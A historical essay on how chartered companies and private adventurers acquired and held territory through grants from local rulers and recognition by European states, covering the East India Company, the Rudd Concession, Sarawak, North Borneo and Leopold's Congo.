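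The Company's first argument relied on a concession of 1891. Lobengula, the king of the Matabele, had given Eduard Lippert, a German financier, the exclusive right to lay out, grant and lease farms, townships and grazing land, which the Company later bought. The Company said that Lobengula had in effect sold the whole country. Lord Sumner, who delivered the judgment, found nothing in the document that transferred land. It was at most a personal contract that let Lippert allot land to others in Lobengula's name. The Company had not followed its terms, since it made grants in its own name and never paid the yearly fee.

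The Company also based its claim on occupation. It had held the land openly for years, sold it, fixed the prices and kept the money, and the Crown had never formally annexed the country. Sumner answered that the Company had held the land as the Crown's administrator, and that "occupation is not title". He also reasoned that the Crown did not need to proclaim annexation. The Company had defeated Lobengula in 1893, with some help from Crown forces, and under settled constitutional practice "that conquest was on behalf of the Crown". The Crown then showed that it meant to control the land by issuing Orders in Council in 1894 and 1898 that set up a system of white settlement and native reserves.

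Sumner gave the Africans' claim little respect. He placed their institutions near the bottom of a scale of social organization and held that the Crown had used the same Orders to extinguish any rights they had. He also reasoned that their ownership would have been "fatally inconsistent with white settlement of the country". That explains why the government did not want them to own the land, but it does not show that they had never owned it.

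The Company was entitled to recover the proper costs of administration. While it governed, it could go on selling land and use the proceeds to cover these costs, including those of past years. If the Crown ended the Company's rule, the Crown had to ensure that the Company recovered any balance, from further land sales or from public funds. The Company received nothing for its services, but it kept its mineral rights, which it held under the Rudd Concession, a separate grant from Lobengula, and which the Crown had always treated as private property.

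The Company had told its shareholders for years that it owned the country, and it had conquered the land largely with its own men, but it seems to have had no way to resist the ruling. Settlers paid for land because the Company's grants gave them a title that nobody could dispute. Police could keep other people off a farm, but they could not give a buyer a title that a bank or court would accept. Sumner held that the grants gave such a title only because the Company made them on behalf of the Crown. In 1891 the High Commissioner had already ordered the courts by proclamation not to recognize any concession from a chief until the Secretary of State had approved it.

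### Money in London

The right to reimbursement mattered because the British South Africa Company had governed at a loss from the beginning. According to the Privy Council, it covered the losses from its own resources, which meant investors' capital. In 1898 it proposed that the losses should eventually become a public debt of the colony, but the government refused. The Company received £3.75 million from Britain when its rule ended in 1923. Until then it could govern only as long as its shareholders were prepared to wait. Cheaper labor would have reduced the losses substantially, because much of the money went on building roads, bridges, telegraphs and railways.

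The East India Company needed London mainly as a place to sell. It brought home textiles, tea and spices and auctioned them at its headquarters in the City of London. The law barred other English merchants from this trade, so the Company could raise prices by limiting how much it brought to auction. Adam Smith complained in *The Wealth of Nations* that the English public paid for the Company's extra profits and its waste through the price of these goods.

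The Company raised capital by selling stock and bonds to investors in London, and Parliament could intervene in that market too. In May 1767 the shareholders voted to raise their dividend to 12.5 percent. *The Supreme Court in Conflict* recounts that an Act the following month capped the dividend at 10 percent and stopped the Company from declaring another dividend before the next session of Parliament.

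Smith also collected figures for the Company's income in these years. An account that arrived from India in 1768 put the net revenue of its new territories, after military costs, at about £2.05 million a year. The Company's chairman told the House of Commons that its annual trading profit was at least £400,000, and its accountant said at least £500,000. If Britain had closed the London market to the Company, it would have lost profit equal to between a fifth and a quarter of its net territorial revenue.

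Those numbers seem to support a strong objection that land revenue freed the Company from its home market. The directors had long hoped for something like this. In 1691 they held up the Dutch company as a model because its local revenues sustained an army and a government in Asia. Bengal gave the English company more revenue than those directors could have expected, and it could lose its whole trading profit and still have about £2 million a year.

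People in Bengal paid their taxes in rupees, but the Company had large bills to pay in pounds. A 10 percent dividend on its capital of £3.2 million cost £320,000 a year, and it had also promised the British government £400,000 a year. Together these came to £720,000, or about 35 percent of the net revenue from India, and the Company still had to pay for ships, salaries in London and interest on its bonds. Shipping silver home would have drained Bengal of the coin people used to pay their taxes.

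The East India Company used tax money to buy Indian goods and sold them in London for pounds. It also used bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay a sum in another place at a later date. An official who wanted to send his savings home handed over rupees to the Company's treasury in Calcutta and received a bill that the Company would pay in pounds in London. The Company spent the rupees in India and relied on its London sales to cover the bill. If the bills from India grew faster than the sales, the Company could run out of money in London while it was still collecting taxes in Calcutta.

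In the crisis that led to the rescue of 1773, Smith reports, the Company had accepted more than £1.2 million in bills from India, well over half of its supposed net revenue for a full year. It also owed money to the Bank of England, the customs and the Treasury. The crisis was only partly a problem of moving money, because the Indian surplus had shrunk as well.

The reply to the objection is therefore right about the shareholders and directors, who needed pounds, but less convincing about the Company's government in Calcutta, which paid its soldiers and clerks in rupees. Officials there also had a partial substitute for London, because some already sent their private fortunes home through the Dutch, French and Danish companies. If Britain had closed its market, the men in Bengal might have kept the taxes and the army and abandoned the shareholders. Nobody tried this, so we cannot tell from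 the records how long such a government would have lasted. Cheaper soldiers would have left the government in Calcutta with a bigger surplus in rupees, but would not have helped the directors pay a dividend in London.

The Company had no goods of its own to auction in London from 1833, but it went on ruling until 1858. The Act of 1833 gave its shareholders a dividend of 10.5 percent, or £630,000 a year, and charged it to the revenues of India.

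The Company still had to turn its Indian tax revenues into pounds, and after 1833 private merchants did much of this work. A merchant who wanted to buy Indian cotton or indigo could pay the Company pounds in London and receive a bill for rupees, which its treasury in India would pay out of taxes. The Company itself no longer needed to sell goods in Britain, but it still depended on merchants who could sell them there.

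## Why did companies seek grants from Asian and African rulers?

A royal charter meant little to a customs officer at Surat or a weaver in Bengal. To trade and collect taxes in India, the East India Company needed the cooperation of people who took orders from the Mughal emperor or his governors. During the Company's first century and a half, these rulers could hurt it badly by withdrawing their permission. They lost most of that power after 1757, but the Company kept asking for grants. In 1888 Cecil Rhodes also worked to get a grant from an African king, and then ignored the king's objections.

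### What a grant was good for

A decree from the emperor was called a farman, while his ministers, governors and sons issued lesser orders under other names, according to Banglapedia. In 1651 Shah Shuja, an emperor's son who governed Bengal, let the Company trade there for a flat 3,000 rupees a year instead of the usual duties. Local officers kept stopping its boats and demanding more. They alleged that private cargo was traveling in the Company's name, and they were probably often right, since many of its employees also traded for themselves.

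A decree from higher up helped protect companies against such officers. The Company's men at Madras wanted a farman in 1690 even though they had stayed out of the Company's recent war with the empire. They feared the "exactions & fresh demands of every new nabob", according to Temple, Oldham and colleagues (1929), in *Indian Antiquary Vol 58*. A grant also helped against European rivals, who were competing for the emperor's favor. While the Company's envoys were at court that winter, a Dutch representative tried to turn the emperor against them.

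The Company could use a Mughal grant against other English people too. When it sent an embassy to Delhi in 1715, its officials in Bombay insisted that any new farman (imperial grant) bar Britons from living in Mughal territory without a Company license. Mughal officers would then have enforced the Company's monopoly against unlicensed Britons in India, as the Admiralty did on the Thames.

The directors also used English grants to escape Mughal authority. They held Bombay from Charles II, not the emperor, and by the 1680s they were trying to move their headquarters there from Surat, where Mughal officials could seize their goods and staff. Their English charter let them make war on non-Christian rulers, and in 1686 they went to war with the empire.

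### The war of 1686–90

The directors hoped to become independent of Mughal control. The fighting began in Bengal and spread to the west coast, where the Company seized Mughal ships. Sir John Child, the governor of Bombay, also took grain meant for a Mughal army. In February 1689 Sidi Yakut Khan, the emperor's admiral, landed about 14,000 men at Bombay and soon held everything except the castle and a strip of land beside it. Much of the garrison deserted to him. At Surat, Mughal officials put the Company's agents in irons.

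In December 1689 Child and his council drew up a list of requests for three envoys to take to the emperor, Aurangzeb. The first were for free trade and a single customs duty, according to *The Mission of George Weldon and Abraham Navarro to the Court of Aurangzeb* (Das, 1929). They also asked that a quarrel in one port not bring the emperor's displeasure on the English in all the others. One account describes the envoys prostrating themselves with their hands tied, although their own diary does not mention it.

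Aurangzeb pardoned the Company in February 1690. He required it to pay 150,000 rupees (one printed version of the decree gives 160,000), return the goods it had taken and follow the old customs of the port. He also ordered Child's expulsion, apparently unaware that Child had died. John Vaux, the deputy governor of Bombay, had to stay in Surat as a hostage until the Company met these terms. Sidi Yakut left Bombay in June, by which time plague and fighting had reduced the English there to about seventy men.

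The Company regained its trade on decent terms. It could coin its own bullion, and it would pay no more duty on goods from the interior than under an earlier emperor. But it had gone to war for independence, and Temple and colleagues conclude that the war left its dependence "more complete and obvious than ever". Aurangzeb also had reasons to settle, since neither his ministers nor the leading merchants of Surat wanted the English ruined.

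The Company needed the emperor's permission because he had far more soldiers than it did. With an army large enough to hold Bombay and threaten Surat, it might not have needed a pardon at all. It would still have needed an English charter, since no number of soldiers in Bombay could have opened the London market.

### The farman of 1717

The Company obtained its next important grant with money rather than war. In 1715 it sent an official, John Surman, to the emperor Farrukhsiyar with presents worth 200,000 rupees, more than the fine of 1690. *The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) describes a procession of 160 wagons and 1,200 porters, with a clockmaker to look after the clocks among the gifts. Surman made nineteen requests and later added six, but after a year and a half he had made no progress and was ready to leave.

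While Surman was in Delhi, he spent more each month than Calcutta spent on its garrison. This is one of the few direct comparisons between the Company's spending on a permission and its spending on soldiers. The comparison is rough because the embassy was a temporary expense, unlike the garrison, but the directors evidently thought the farman was worth a lot of money. They complained about the expense during the embassy, then gave Surman a bonus of £5,000.

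It is not clear why the emperor finally agreed. The traditional story is that William Hamilton, the embassy's surgeon, cured him of an illness. Stern points out that the Company told a similar story, possibly just as doubtful, about its first grants in Bengal. The embassy was still handing out presents, and the Company's officials in Bombay were threatening to stop trading at Surat and escorting ships to Arabia.

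The farman freed the Company's goods in Bengal from customs duties for the same 3,000 rupees a year, or about £350, however much it traded. According to Banglapedia's *Farrukh Siyar's Farman*, related orders let the head of a trading post issue passes that exempted the Company's goods from inspection. They also let the Company use the mint at Murshidabad three days a week, if this did not harm the nawab's interests, and rent more villages around Calcutta, if the provincial revenue officer agreed. A catalog entry for The National Archives' *Miscellaneous Firmans* lists 28 orders telling Mughal officers to observe the grant.

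Murshid Quli Khan, the governor of Bengal, objected to transferring 38 villages to the Company and to letting it use the mint, and his officials gave the other privileges only lukewarm support. The Company obtained a nawab's permission for its own mint at Calcutta in 1757, after retaking the city by force. Aitchison and Talbot, in *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds*, list that permission among the papers that accompanied the peace. The emperor's decree had given the Company a claim to these privileges, but for forty years the Company was too weak to make the nawabs honor all of them.

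The Company was also wary of looking too much like a Mughal subject. Surman's party considered renaming Calcutta after the emperor to flatter him, but dropped the idea when they realized the new name might give Mughal officials grounds to tax the town or post their own men there.

### Ruling behind the nawab

After its victory at Plassey in June 1757, the Company could choose the nawabs of Bengal. It put Mir Jafar in office that year. A treaty of September 1760, included in Aitchison and Talbot's collection, provided for his deposition. His replacement, Mir Kasim, transferred three districts to the Company. The Company restored Mir Jafar in 1763 and made treaties with three more nawabs as they took office in 1765, 1766 and 1770. All of these men owed their positions to the Company and signed papers in its favor.

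Robert Clive told the directors that Mir Jafar, as nawab, would serve as a cover and that "all revenues will belong to the Company", according to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. Clive worried that if the Company openly made itself nawab, other Europeans might take offense and refuse to acknowledge it, which would cost it revenue. Mir Jafar's restoration also suited the Dutch, who had wanted him back. He had died by the time the Company received the diwani, but the same reasoning applied to his successor.

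The Company defeated the emperor Shah Alam and his vizier, or chief minister, at Buxar in 1764. On 12 August 1765 Shah Alam granted the Company the diwani. A week later the Company guaranteed him 2.6 million rupees (26 lakhs) a year. This was about £300,000, or about three-quarters of what the Company promised the British government two years later.

A treaty with the vizier, signed between those two dates and included in eCampusOntario's *Treaty Text*, suggests that the emperor's wishes counted for little. The Company agreed to return Benares to the vizier "notwithstanding the grant of the same" by the emperor to the Company. The treaty left Shah Alam two districts to support his dignity and expenses, and English troops could stay at Allahabad to protect him if he wished.

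The diwani was still useful because the Company had far too few British employees in Bengal to assess and collect the taxes. It left this work to existing officials under an Indian deputy until 1772, and the grant made this easier because the officials could go on serving under a Mughal office. A company that could automate tax collection would have less need for that help, though it would still need people to pay. The directors could also cite the diwani in response when Lord Chatham claimed Bengal for the Crown.

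In 1771 Shah Alam left the Company's protection and returned to Delhi with the help of the Marathas. Warren Hastings stopped the yearly payment to him and in 1773 sold the emperor's two districts to the vizier. The Company kept the revenue of Bengal, and Shah Alam could do nothing about it. This suggests that the Company's rule did not depend on the diwani, since ending the payment that went with the grant should otherwise have put that rule at risk.

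The nawab lost his independence at about the same time. In 1770 the Company promised him 32 lakhs a year, and a letter of 1771 cut the amount while he was a minor. An official text in Qatar Digital Library's *Abstract of Letters from India 1870* describes him as sinking in these years to "the position of a subject of the Company". The text is not neutral, because officials wrote it to answer a later nawab who relied on the old treaties. But they admitted that the change differed from an ordinary conquest only because he was too weak to resist.

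Between 1757 and about 1772, the grants stopped constraining the Company and began to disguise its power. In 1717 a governor could hold back part of what the emperor had granted, but by 1772 neither the nawab nor the emperor could take anything back from the Company. I would date the decisive moment to Plassey in 1757 based on military strength, and to 1772 based on control of the government.

The Company kept using the Mughal emperor's name after it no longer needed his consent. It struck rupees in Shah Alam's name until 1835, almost thirty years after his death, presumably because people trusted familiar coins and keeping the name had no drawback. Hastings also invoked Mughal authority when it suited him. He dismissed the emperor's power in 1784 but relied on Mughal law to defend his conduct at Benares.

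### The Rudd Concession

Lobengula, the king of the Matabele, was in a stronger position than Shah Alam when he made his grant, because he still had an army that no company had defeated. On 30 October 1888 he put his mark to a concession for Charles Rudd, Rhodes's business partner. It gave Rudd's group exclusive charge of all the metals and minerals in Lobengula's kingdom, with full power to do whatever they thought necessary to extract them. They could also keep out anyone else who came looking for land or minerals. In return they promised Lobengula £100 a month, 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and an armed steamboat on the Zambezi.

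Lobengula could not read the document, and the terms he heard were much narrower. Charles Helm, a missionary who interpreted for him, reported that Rudd's party had promised to bring no more than ten white men to work in the country, not to dig near towns, and to obey the king's laws. The written concession contained none of these promises.

Other Europeans soon warned Lobengula that he had signed away his country. Early in 1889 he announced in a newspaper that he was suspending the concession, and he sent two envoys to Queen Victoria. The colonial secretary advised him not to give away too much. In August Lobengula wrote that he would not recognize the paper, because it contained neither his words nor the words of the men who had obtained it. The Crown granted Rhodes's company its charter two months later.

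The concession helped Rhodes in London even though the ruler who granted it had repudiated it. Rhodes could present himself to ministers as the holder of rights to develop, and he brought rival promoters into his scheme instead of fighting them. The government wanted to keep the Portuguese and the Boers out of the region without paying to govern it, and a signed grant to British subjects helped it do so. The charter allowed the Company to use its concessions so far as they were valid, but did not settle whether they were.

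The concession granted rights to minerals but no power to govern. Van der Linden (2017), in *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)*, distinguishes *imperium*, sovereignty over territory, from *dominium*, property rights in land. Rudd had obtained neither, since a right to dig for gold is narrower than ownership of the land. Yet in 1890 the Company sent an armed column of settlers and police into Mashonaland, to the northeast, and began to govern there. The Company seems to have worried more about Lobengula's army than about his letters, since the column's route avoided his main settlements.

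### Did the treaties bind anybody?

One objection is that these treaties were fraud or theater. Rulers often could not read them, and some signed away large territories for as little as twenty pieces of cloth. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, dismissed them as pieces of paper with Africans' crosses at the bottom. The jurist Carl Schmitt, whom Van der Linden quotes, held that a European state taking colonial land did not legally succeed to anything, even if it had made treaties with local rulers and chose to consider those treaties binding.

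Europeans collected many treaties with African rulers because their governments could use them as title deeds against one another. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley claimed to have made more than 400 for the king of the Belgians' venture in the Congo. A deed is valid only if the seller owned what he sold, so a government that relied on a treaty of cession had to treat the African signatory as having sovereignty to give. Yet the same governments said that "uncivilized" peoples had no sovereignty and stood outside international law. Lassa Oppenheim, a leading authority on that law, could only suggest that such rulers were "in some way or another" international persons.

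Some legal scholars call this misrecognition, using an idea from the political theorist Patchen Markell. They mean that Europeans misunderstood what their own practice depended on, not that they mistook the identity of African rulers. European states presented their sovereignty as inherent, but they got their title to African land from the signatures of people whose sovereignty they denied.

This argument explains why a company would want the signature, and it is a good reply to the view that the treaties were only for show. It is less persuasive as evidence that the treaties restrained anyone. European rivals could use a treaty in disputes with each other because each had an army and a foreign ministry. Lobengula could only complain about the company in writing to the government that was about to charter it.

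Van der Linden asks whether European parties systematically broke the treaties in British Nigeria, French Equatorial Africa and German Cameroon, and whether former colonial powers might now bear responsibility under international law. These questions make sense only if the treaties created obligations. A ruler may have had a valid legal complaint even though no court would hear it, but the lack of a court mattered more to the companies at the time than whether the complaint was valid.

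The English themselves once had to accept a document that did not match what they thought they had agreed. In March 1690 Vaux received Aurangzeb's farman at Surat in a gilded box and carried it to the Company's trading post in a triumphant procession. The Company's men discovered the mismatch when they had the farman translated from Persian. They called it a "sham", Temple and colleagues record, but they complied because Sidi Yakut's men were still in Bombay.

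Lobengula had no comparable hold over Rhodes's company after its forces defeated him in 1893. The company kept the mineral rights it claimed under the Rudd Concession until 1933, when the government of Southern Rhodesia bought them for £2 million.

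## What did recognition by other states add, and what happened without it?

Cecil Rhodes used Lobengula's signature to win a British charter. Other nineteenth-century adventurers hoped a ruler's signature would be enough by itself. They paid a sultan or chief for the right to govern part of his country, then presented themselves to the world as its government.

The historian Steven Press describes this as buying sovereignty. In *Stanford historian follows trail of mercenary European adventurers*, a Stanford University interview about his book *Rogue Empires*, he traces the practice to a few fringe figures in Borneo. They promoted the idea that anyone with enough money, whatever his background, could buy an empire and build a business on it without authorization from other states. Europeans tried the same thing in Africa in the 1880s. By Press's figures, private companies or individuals had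 political control of 30.7 percent of the continent's land at some point.

Money could buy a signature on a treaty granting territory, but keeping the territory depended more on being useful to a strong state. Such a state could protect the buyer for decades without formally recognizing him. Formal recognition helped mainly against rival colonial powers, and it usually came with conditions.

### Sarawak

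James Brooke, a former East India Company soldier, took his own ship to Borneo and became raja, or ruler, of Sarawak in 1841 by agreement with the Sultan of Brunei. His family ruled the country until 1946, practically as a "personal fiefdom", according to The Gazette's *Sarawak*. Brooke was a British subject governing foreign land under a foreign ruler's grant, which posed a problem that a company would have faced too.

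The Royal Navy helped Brooke long before the British government would define his status. In 1846 ships under Sir Thomas Cochrane captured Brunei's capital, the Sultan fled into the jungle, and Brooke obtained a new grant. Joseph Hume, a hostile member of Parliament, complained that Brooke had never paid the $2,000 a year he owed under the old grant and had now escaped the debt.

The United States was the first country to deal with Brooke as a ruler. According to the Sarawak Tribune (2025), Brooke said that the American president had written to him as the ruler of Sarawak and that an American envoy had proposed a convention giving each country's ships the same privileges in the other's ports. This recognition seems to have changed very little. The treaty the envoy signed in June 1850 was with Brunei, and the United States took no part in defending Sarawak.

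British recognition was harder to get. Brooke and his London agent were seeking it by 1844. That year the agent told a minister that the Sultan had ceded the land for a "commercial establishment", which Irwin (1955) considers a misunderstanding of the grant. In 1855 the British consul in Brunei suggested that the government also accredit him to Sarawak as an independent state. Lord Clarendon, the foreign secretary, refused. *Raja James Brooke and Sarawak* (Wright, 1972) explains that Clarendon accepted that the Queen could lawfully let a subject become sovereign of a foreign country, but only in exceptional circumstances.

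Clarendon also threatened that if Brooke turned the consul away, Britain would have to tell the people of Sarawak that he was breaking English law. If Brooke stopped insisting on recognition, his authority would remain "undisturbed and unquestioned". The threat suggests that Clarendon thought Brooke's standing with his subjects depended partly on what Britain said about him.

In August 1863 the Cabinet agreed to appoint a consul to Sarawak because, in the words Wright quotes, this was "the most direct and least formal method" of recognizing the country. A consul normally obtains an exequatur, a document in which the local sovereign accepts him, but officials told this one to get his acceptance from the "local authorities". In June 1865 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had meant to recognize Brooke as a sovereign. Earl Russell, the foreign secretary, replied only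 that the Sultan seemed to have given Brooke an independent position and that the government's lawyers did not object to a consul, according to Hansard.

This vagueness let officials change their minds. According to Wright, Julian Pauncefote of the Foreign Office wrote in 1877 that the Queen could recognize Brooke's successor as a sovereign prince but had not yet done so. Wright dates British recognition to the consul's appointment. Irwin, in *The Partition of Borneo*, puts Britain's final admission of Sarawak's independence in 1888. The two historians' dates are 25 years apart, and the Brookes governed Sarawak throughout that time.

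Appointing a consul did not help Sarawak to expand either. By Irwin's account, Sarawak made its two largest territorial gains up to that time in 1853 and 1861, before the consul arrived. From 1868 the Foreign Office repeatedly stopped James Brooke's nephew and successor, Charles, from acquiring the district of Baram from Brunei. It relied on an 1847 treaty in which the Sultan had promised not to cede land to another nation or its subjects without British consent.

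Irwin points out that the Foreign Office was inconsistent. In effect, Britain treated Charles Brooke as a subject when he asked for a ruler's rights, even though it treated him as a foreign ruler when that restricted him. If Sarawak was an independent state, the treaty gave Britain an argument for stopping the transfer, but the Foreign Office denied that it was. If Brooke was instead a British subject who held land from the Sultan, the treaty did not forbid the Sultan to give him more.

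For Charles Brooke, recognition was also a question of rank. In 1869 the British court offered to receive him as "Mr. Brooke, Raja of Sarawak", and he stayed away in protest. In 1874 the court presented him as His Highness and placed him just below the Indian maharajas.

### North Borneo

The Americans who tried to copy Brooke had much less help. In 1865 Charles Lee Moses, the United States consul in Brunei, used his official position to persuade the Sultan to lease him most of northern Borneo for ten years. He promised $9,500 a year and passed the lease to a company in Hong Kong. Its president, Joseph Torrey, took the title of Supreme Ruler of the northern portion of Borneo. His settlement of ten Americans and sixty Chinese laborers had failed by the end of 1866.

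Torrey then went to New York, but investors there would not back him. He also told the American government that its navy needed a base on one of his islands, but the government was not interested. The two failures are hard to separate, because a government's support might have made investors more willing to pay, and having money might have led a government to take Torrey more seriously.

Torrey sold his rights to Baron von Overbeck, the Austro-Hungarian consul in Hong Kong, whose partner was Alfred Dent, a British merchant. In December 1877 the Sultan of Brunei and one of his ministers granted the two men new rights over the north of the island for $15,000 a year. The grants gave Overbeck power of life and death over the inhabitants, and the right to make laws, coin money, raise an army and navy, and collect taxes. The main condition was that the rights would lapse if payments stopped for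 three years in a row.

The Sultan of Brunei did not rule most of the territory he had granted. The Sultan of Sulu, whose islands lay to the northeast, also claimed much of it, so Overbeck bought a second grant from him in January 1878 for another $5,000 a year. By then Overbeck was convinced that no enterprise in Borneo could survive without British goodwill, and he accepted a clause in the Sulu grant that required British approval. He was one of the most successful of Press's adventurers, and he agreed to this clause even though they supposedly believed that a buyer did not need permission from other states.

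Overbeck was right to worry about other powers. In July 1878 the Sultan of Sulu surrendered to Spain, which then claimed his lands in Borneo. On 4 September a Spanish warship entered the harbor of Sandakan, where William Pryer was the partners' administrator. He had a staff of two men and "a couple of China boys". The Spanish commander threatened to open fire unless Pryer raised the Spanish flag within two days. Pryer refused, and the ship left without firing. Irwin explains that the Spanish did not want an international incident.

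Pryer had almost no military force, and the British government had not yet chartered or formally recognised his employers. The Spanish commander presumably held back because he thought Britain might respond to an attack on British interests. An adventurer with the same papers but no powerful country behind him could not have counted on that restraint.

The Dutch, who governed the south of the island, also objected. In 1879 sailors from a Dutch gunboat raised their flag at Batu Tinagat, inside the area that Dent claimed. In London the Dutch ambassador argued that an establishment under British protection would violate an 1824 treaty. His government could tolerate a neighbouring private business but worried that it would become a cover for British expansion. When the Dutch government learned that Britain intended to grant a charter, it complained that this would create "a tie between the Company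 receiving and the Government bestowing it".

Dent had recruited a banker in Parliament, an admiral and a retired diplomat to lobby for that tie. In the Cabinet, Lord Kimberley argued that if Britain did nothing, Spain, Germany or the Netherlands might annex the country, and that Spain and Germany would shut out British trade. William Gladstone, the prime minister, defended the charter, arguing that a company would exploit the grants anyway and that only a charter would let the government restrain it.

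The charter of November 1881 consisted almost entirely of restrictions. The company had to remain British, could not transfer its territory without consent, and had to let the government control its relations with other countries. It also had to open its ports to the Royal Navy and get approval for its chief representative in Borneo. The charter did not promise military help. Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that it gave Dent no powers he could not have obtained by registering an ordinary company.

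The restrictions did not trouble Dent and his partners. Irwin notes that the charter raised the company's prestige in Borneo and the value of its shares in London. Investors apparently valued a formal tie to a state even when the state promised nothing, perhaps because they assumed Britain would not let a company it had chartered fall into foreign hands.

Other governments soon negotiated with Britain over the company's territory. In the Madrid Protocol of March 1885, Spain gave up its claims in Borneo, and in return Britain and Germany recognized its sovereignty over the Sulu islands. Britain secured the company's eastern border by accepting Spanish rule over the Sultan who had sold the land.

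The border with the Dutch took longer to settle. In 1883 the company's governor, William Treacher, steamed past two Dutch gunboats, raised his flag on the bank of the Seboekoe River and had the company's initials carved on a tree. The Dutch chopped the mark down after he left. Settling the border took an agreement between the British and Dutch governments, which accepted a compromise line in 1891. By then the company's territory was also a British protectorate. Since 1888 Britain had given it full military support and left its internal affairs to the company's officials.

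### How Leopold won recognition for the Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium wanted a colony, but his government did not. So he worked through a private body he controlled, the International Association of the Congo, and paid Henry Morton Stanley to found stations and collect treaties along the Congo River. By 1884 the Association had a flag and a chain of stations but governed very little of the river basin. Portugal claimed the mouth of the river, and France had a treaty with a ruler farther inland.

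In April 1884 the United States recognized the Association's flag as that of a friendly government. Leopold's lobbyist in Washington, the former diplomat Henry Sanford, had promised free trade and presented the project as philanthropy. The same month, Leopold promised France first refusal if the Association ever sold its territory. This reassured the French and gave Britain and Germany a reason to preserve the Association, because its collapse would probably have given France the region.

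Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, privately thought the scheme was a swindle. But he wanted German merchants to be able to trade in the Congo, and Germany recognized the Association on 8 November 1884. A week later he opened the Berlin Conference on Africa. Britain recognized the Association in December, and most of the other participating powers had done so by the time the conference closed in February 1885. The introduction to *How to Start an Empire* (2017), a Toynbee Prize Foundation conversation with Press, describes the conference as the point at which Leopold and Bismarck gave such private empires European legitimacy.

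Sheehan, reviewing *Rogue Empires*, describes an awkward legal choice for the powers. If private treaties with African rulers were valid, the buyers held absolute power over the territory, whether they were states, companies or individuals. If the treaties were invalid, the land still belonged to the African rulers, and Europeans would have to give it back. Britain, France and Germany had their own treaties with African rulers to defend, so they had good reason not to examine Leopold's closely.

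Recognition gave Leopold territory that he could not have taken by force. Britain, France and Germany pressed Portugal to accept a settlement that left the Association a short stretch of coast at the mouth of the Congo, without which it would have had no port. Leopold's new Congo Free State then claimed an area almost eighty times the size of Belgium, much of which his agents had never visited.

The powers could not make the people inside those borders obey. Msiri, who ruled the copper-rich region of Katanga in the southeast, refused to accept the Free State's flag, and one of its expeditions killed him in December 1891. Elsewhere Leopold relied on an army of African soldiers under European officers, many on loan from the Belgian army. Recognition kept other Europeans out while he built that army, and gave him several years to set up a government in the territory he claimed.

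### The conditions attached to the Congo

The Free State forced Congolese people to gather wild rubber, and its soldiers and company guards took hostages, burned villages and killed people who failed to deliver enough. McLynn writes in *Hearts of Darkness* that estimates of the deaths range from five to twenty million, and that nobody kept proper records.

Leopold had won recognition by promising free trade and humane treatment, and his critics used those promises against him. In May 1903 the House of Commons asked the British government to consult the other powers that had signed the Berlin agreement. Roger Casement, the British consul in the Congo, then traveled upriver and collected testimony, and the government published his report in 1904. Casement could investigate because Britain had recognized the Free State and kept a consul there. A private ruler who seeks recognition also has to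 let in foreign officials who can report on him.

The journalist Edmund Morel founded the Congo Reform Association in 1904 and built public pressure in Britain and the United States. Leopold appointed his own commission of inquiry, apparently expecting it to clear him, but in 1905 it confirmed many of the charges. Belgium's parliament voted to annex the Congo in 1908, and Belgium took it over that November. Britain refused to recognize the annexation until 1913, while it waited for evidence of reform.

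No major power formally withdrew recognition of the Congo Free State before Belgium annexed it in 1908. The powers did threaten to reopen the terms of recognition, and many Belgians feared that foreigners would take the Congo if Belgium did not. Belgium also had leverage over Leopold, a constitutional king who had borrowed from the Belgian state and needed Belgian officers. Foreign pressure probably explains the timing of the annexation, but it less clearly explains why Belgium was able to annex the Congo at all.

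The pressure took effect slowly. The annexation came five years after the Commons resolution, and rubber profits continued for most of that time. Leopold also negotiated a good price. Belgium took on the Free State's debts and promised him 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices.

### Two kings without a country

Orélie-Antoine de Tounens, a French lawyer, went to southern Chile and in November 1860 declared himself king of Araucanía. The Mapuche people who lived there had kept their independence from Spain for centuries and were resisting Chile. Some of their leaders seem to have accepted him in the hope of foreign help. In January 1862 Chilean soldiers arrested him. A court declared him insane, and the French consul arranged for him to go home. He tried several times to return before he died in 1878, but he never governed any territory.

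Charles-Marie David de Mayréna had a slightly better start, because in 1888 French officials let him lead an expedition into the highlands of what is now central Vietnam, where French missionaries helped him win over local chiefs. He was supposed to bring the region under French influence, but he made himself king of Sedang instead. He tried to sell his kingdom to France and then looked for British and Belgian support. French officials went to the highlands and took over his agreements with the chiefs. When he tried to return in 1890, France kept him out of Vietnamese ports and officials in Singapore seized his weapons. He died on an island off Malaya that November.

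Neither man obtained recognition, but that does not show that they failed for lack of it, because both also lacked soldiers. French recognition of the kingdom of Araucanía would not have stopped the Chilean patrol unless Chile had believed that French ships would follow. The Mapuche did have fighters, and they resisted Chile until the early 1880s without a king or recognition.

Pryer had as little force as Orélie-Antoine or Mayréna and no more formal recognition, yet a Spanish warship left him alone because Britain had an interest in his success. France had no interest in fighting Chile over Orélie-Antoine. Mayréna was worse off, because the country that might have sponsored him wanted the territory for itself.

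Mayréna's case comes closest to showing the effect of non-recognition alone. He had agreements with chiefs, some money from backers and a plan to bring in weapons. Because no state regarded him as a government, customs officers could treat his guns as contraband. If he had imported enough weapons before he fell out with the French, he might have lasted longer, but a French column would probably have defeated him eventually.

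### Home diplomacy and Gungunhana

The British South Africa Company had a charter, money and armed men, but it still lost territory in a negotiation between states. It wanted a route to the Indian Ocean through Gaza, a kingdom in what is now southern Mozambique. In October 1890 the Company's agent Aurel Schulz made an agreement with Gungunhana, the king of Gaza. The Company would pay him £500 a year and supply 1,000 rifles and 20,000 cartridges in return for mineral and trading rights. But Portugal claimed that Gungunhana was already its vassal.

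The Company delivered the rifles early in 1891. That May a small Company force defeated a larger Portuguese one at Macequece, near the present border between Zimbabwe and Mozambique. Some of the Company's men set out for the port of Beira, which they might well have captured. A British officer met them with orders from the High Commissioner in South Africa to turn back, and they obeyed.

On 11 June 1891 Britain and Portugal signed a treaty that put most of Gaza on the Portuguese side of the border. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, wanted a settlement with Portugal, partly because he feared that further humiliation might bring down its monarchy. The Company kept much of the highland it wanted and got a right of passage to the coast, but its agreement with Gungunhana was now useless. He had sent envoys to London to ask for British protection, without success. Portuguese troops captured him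 in 1895 and sent him into exile.

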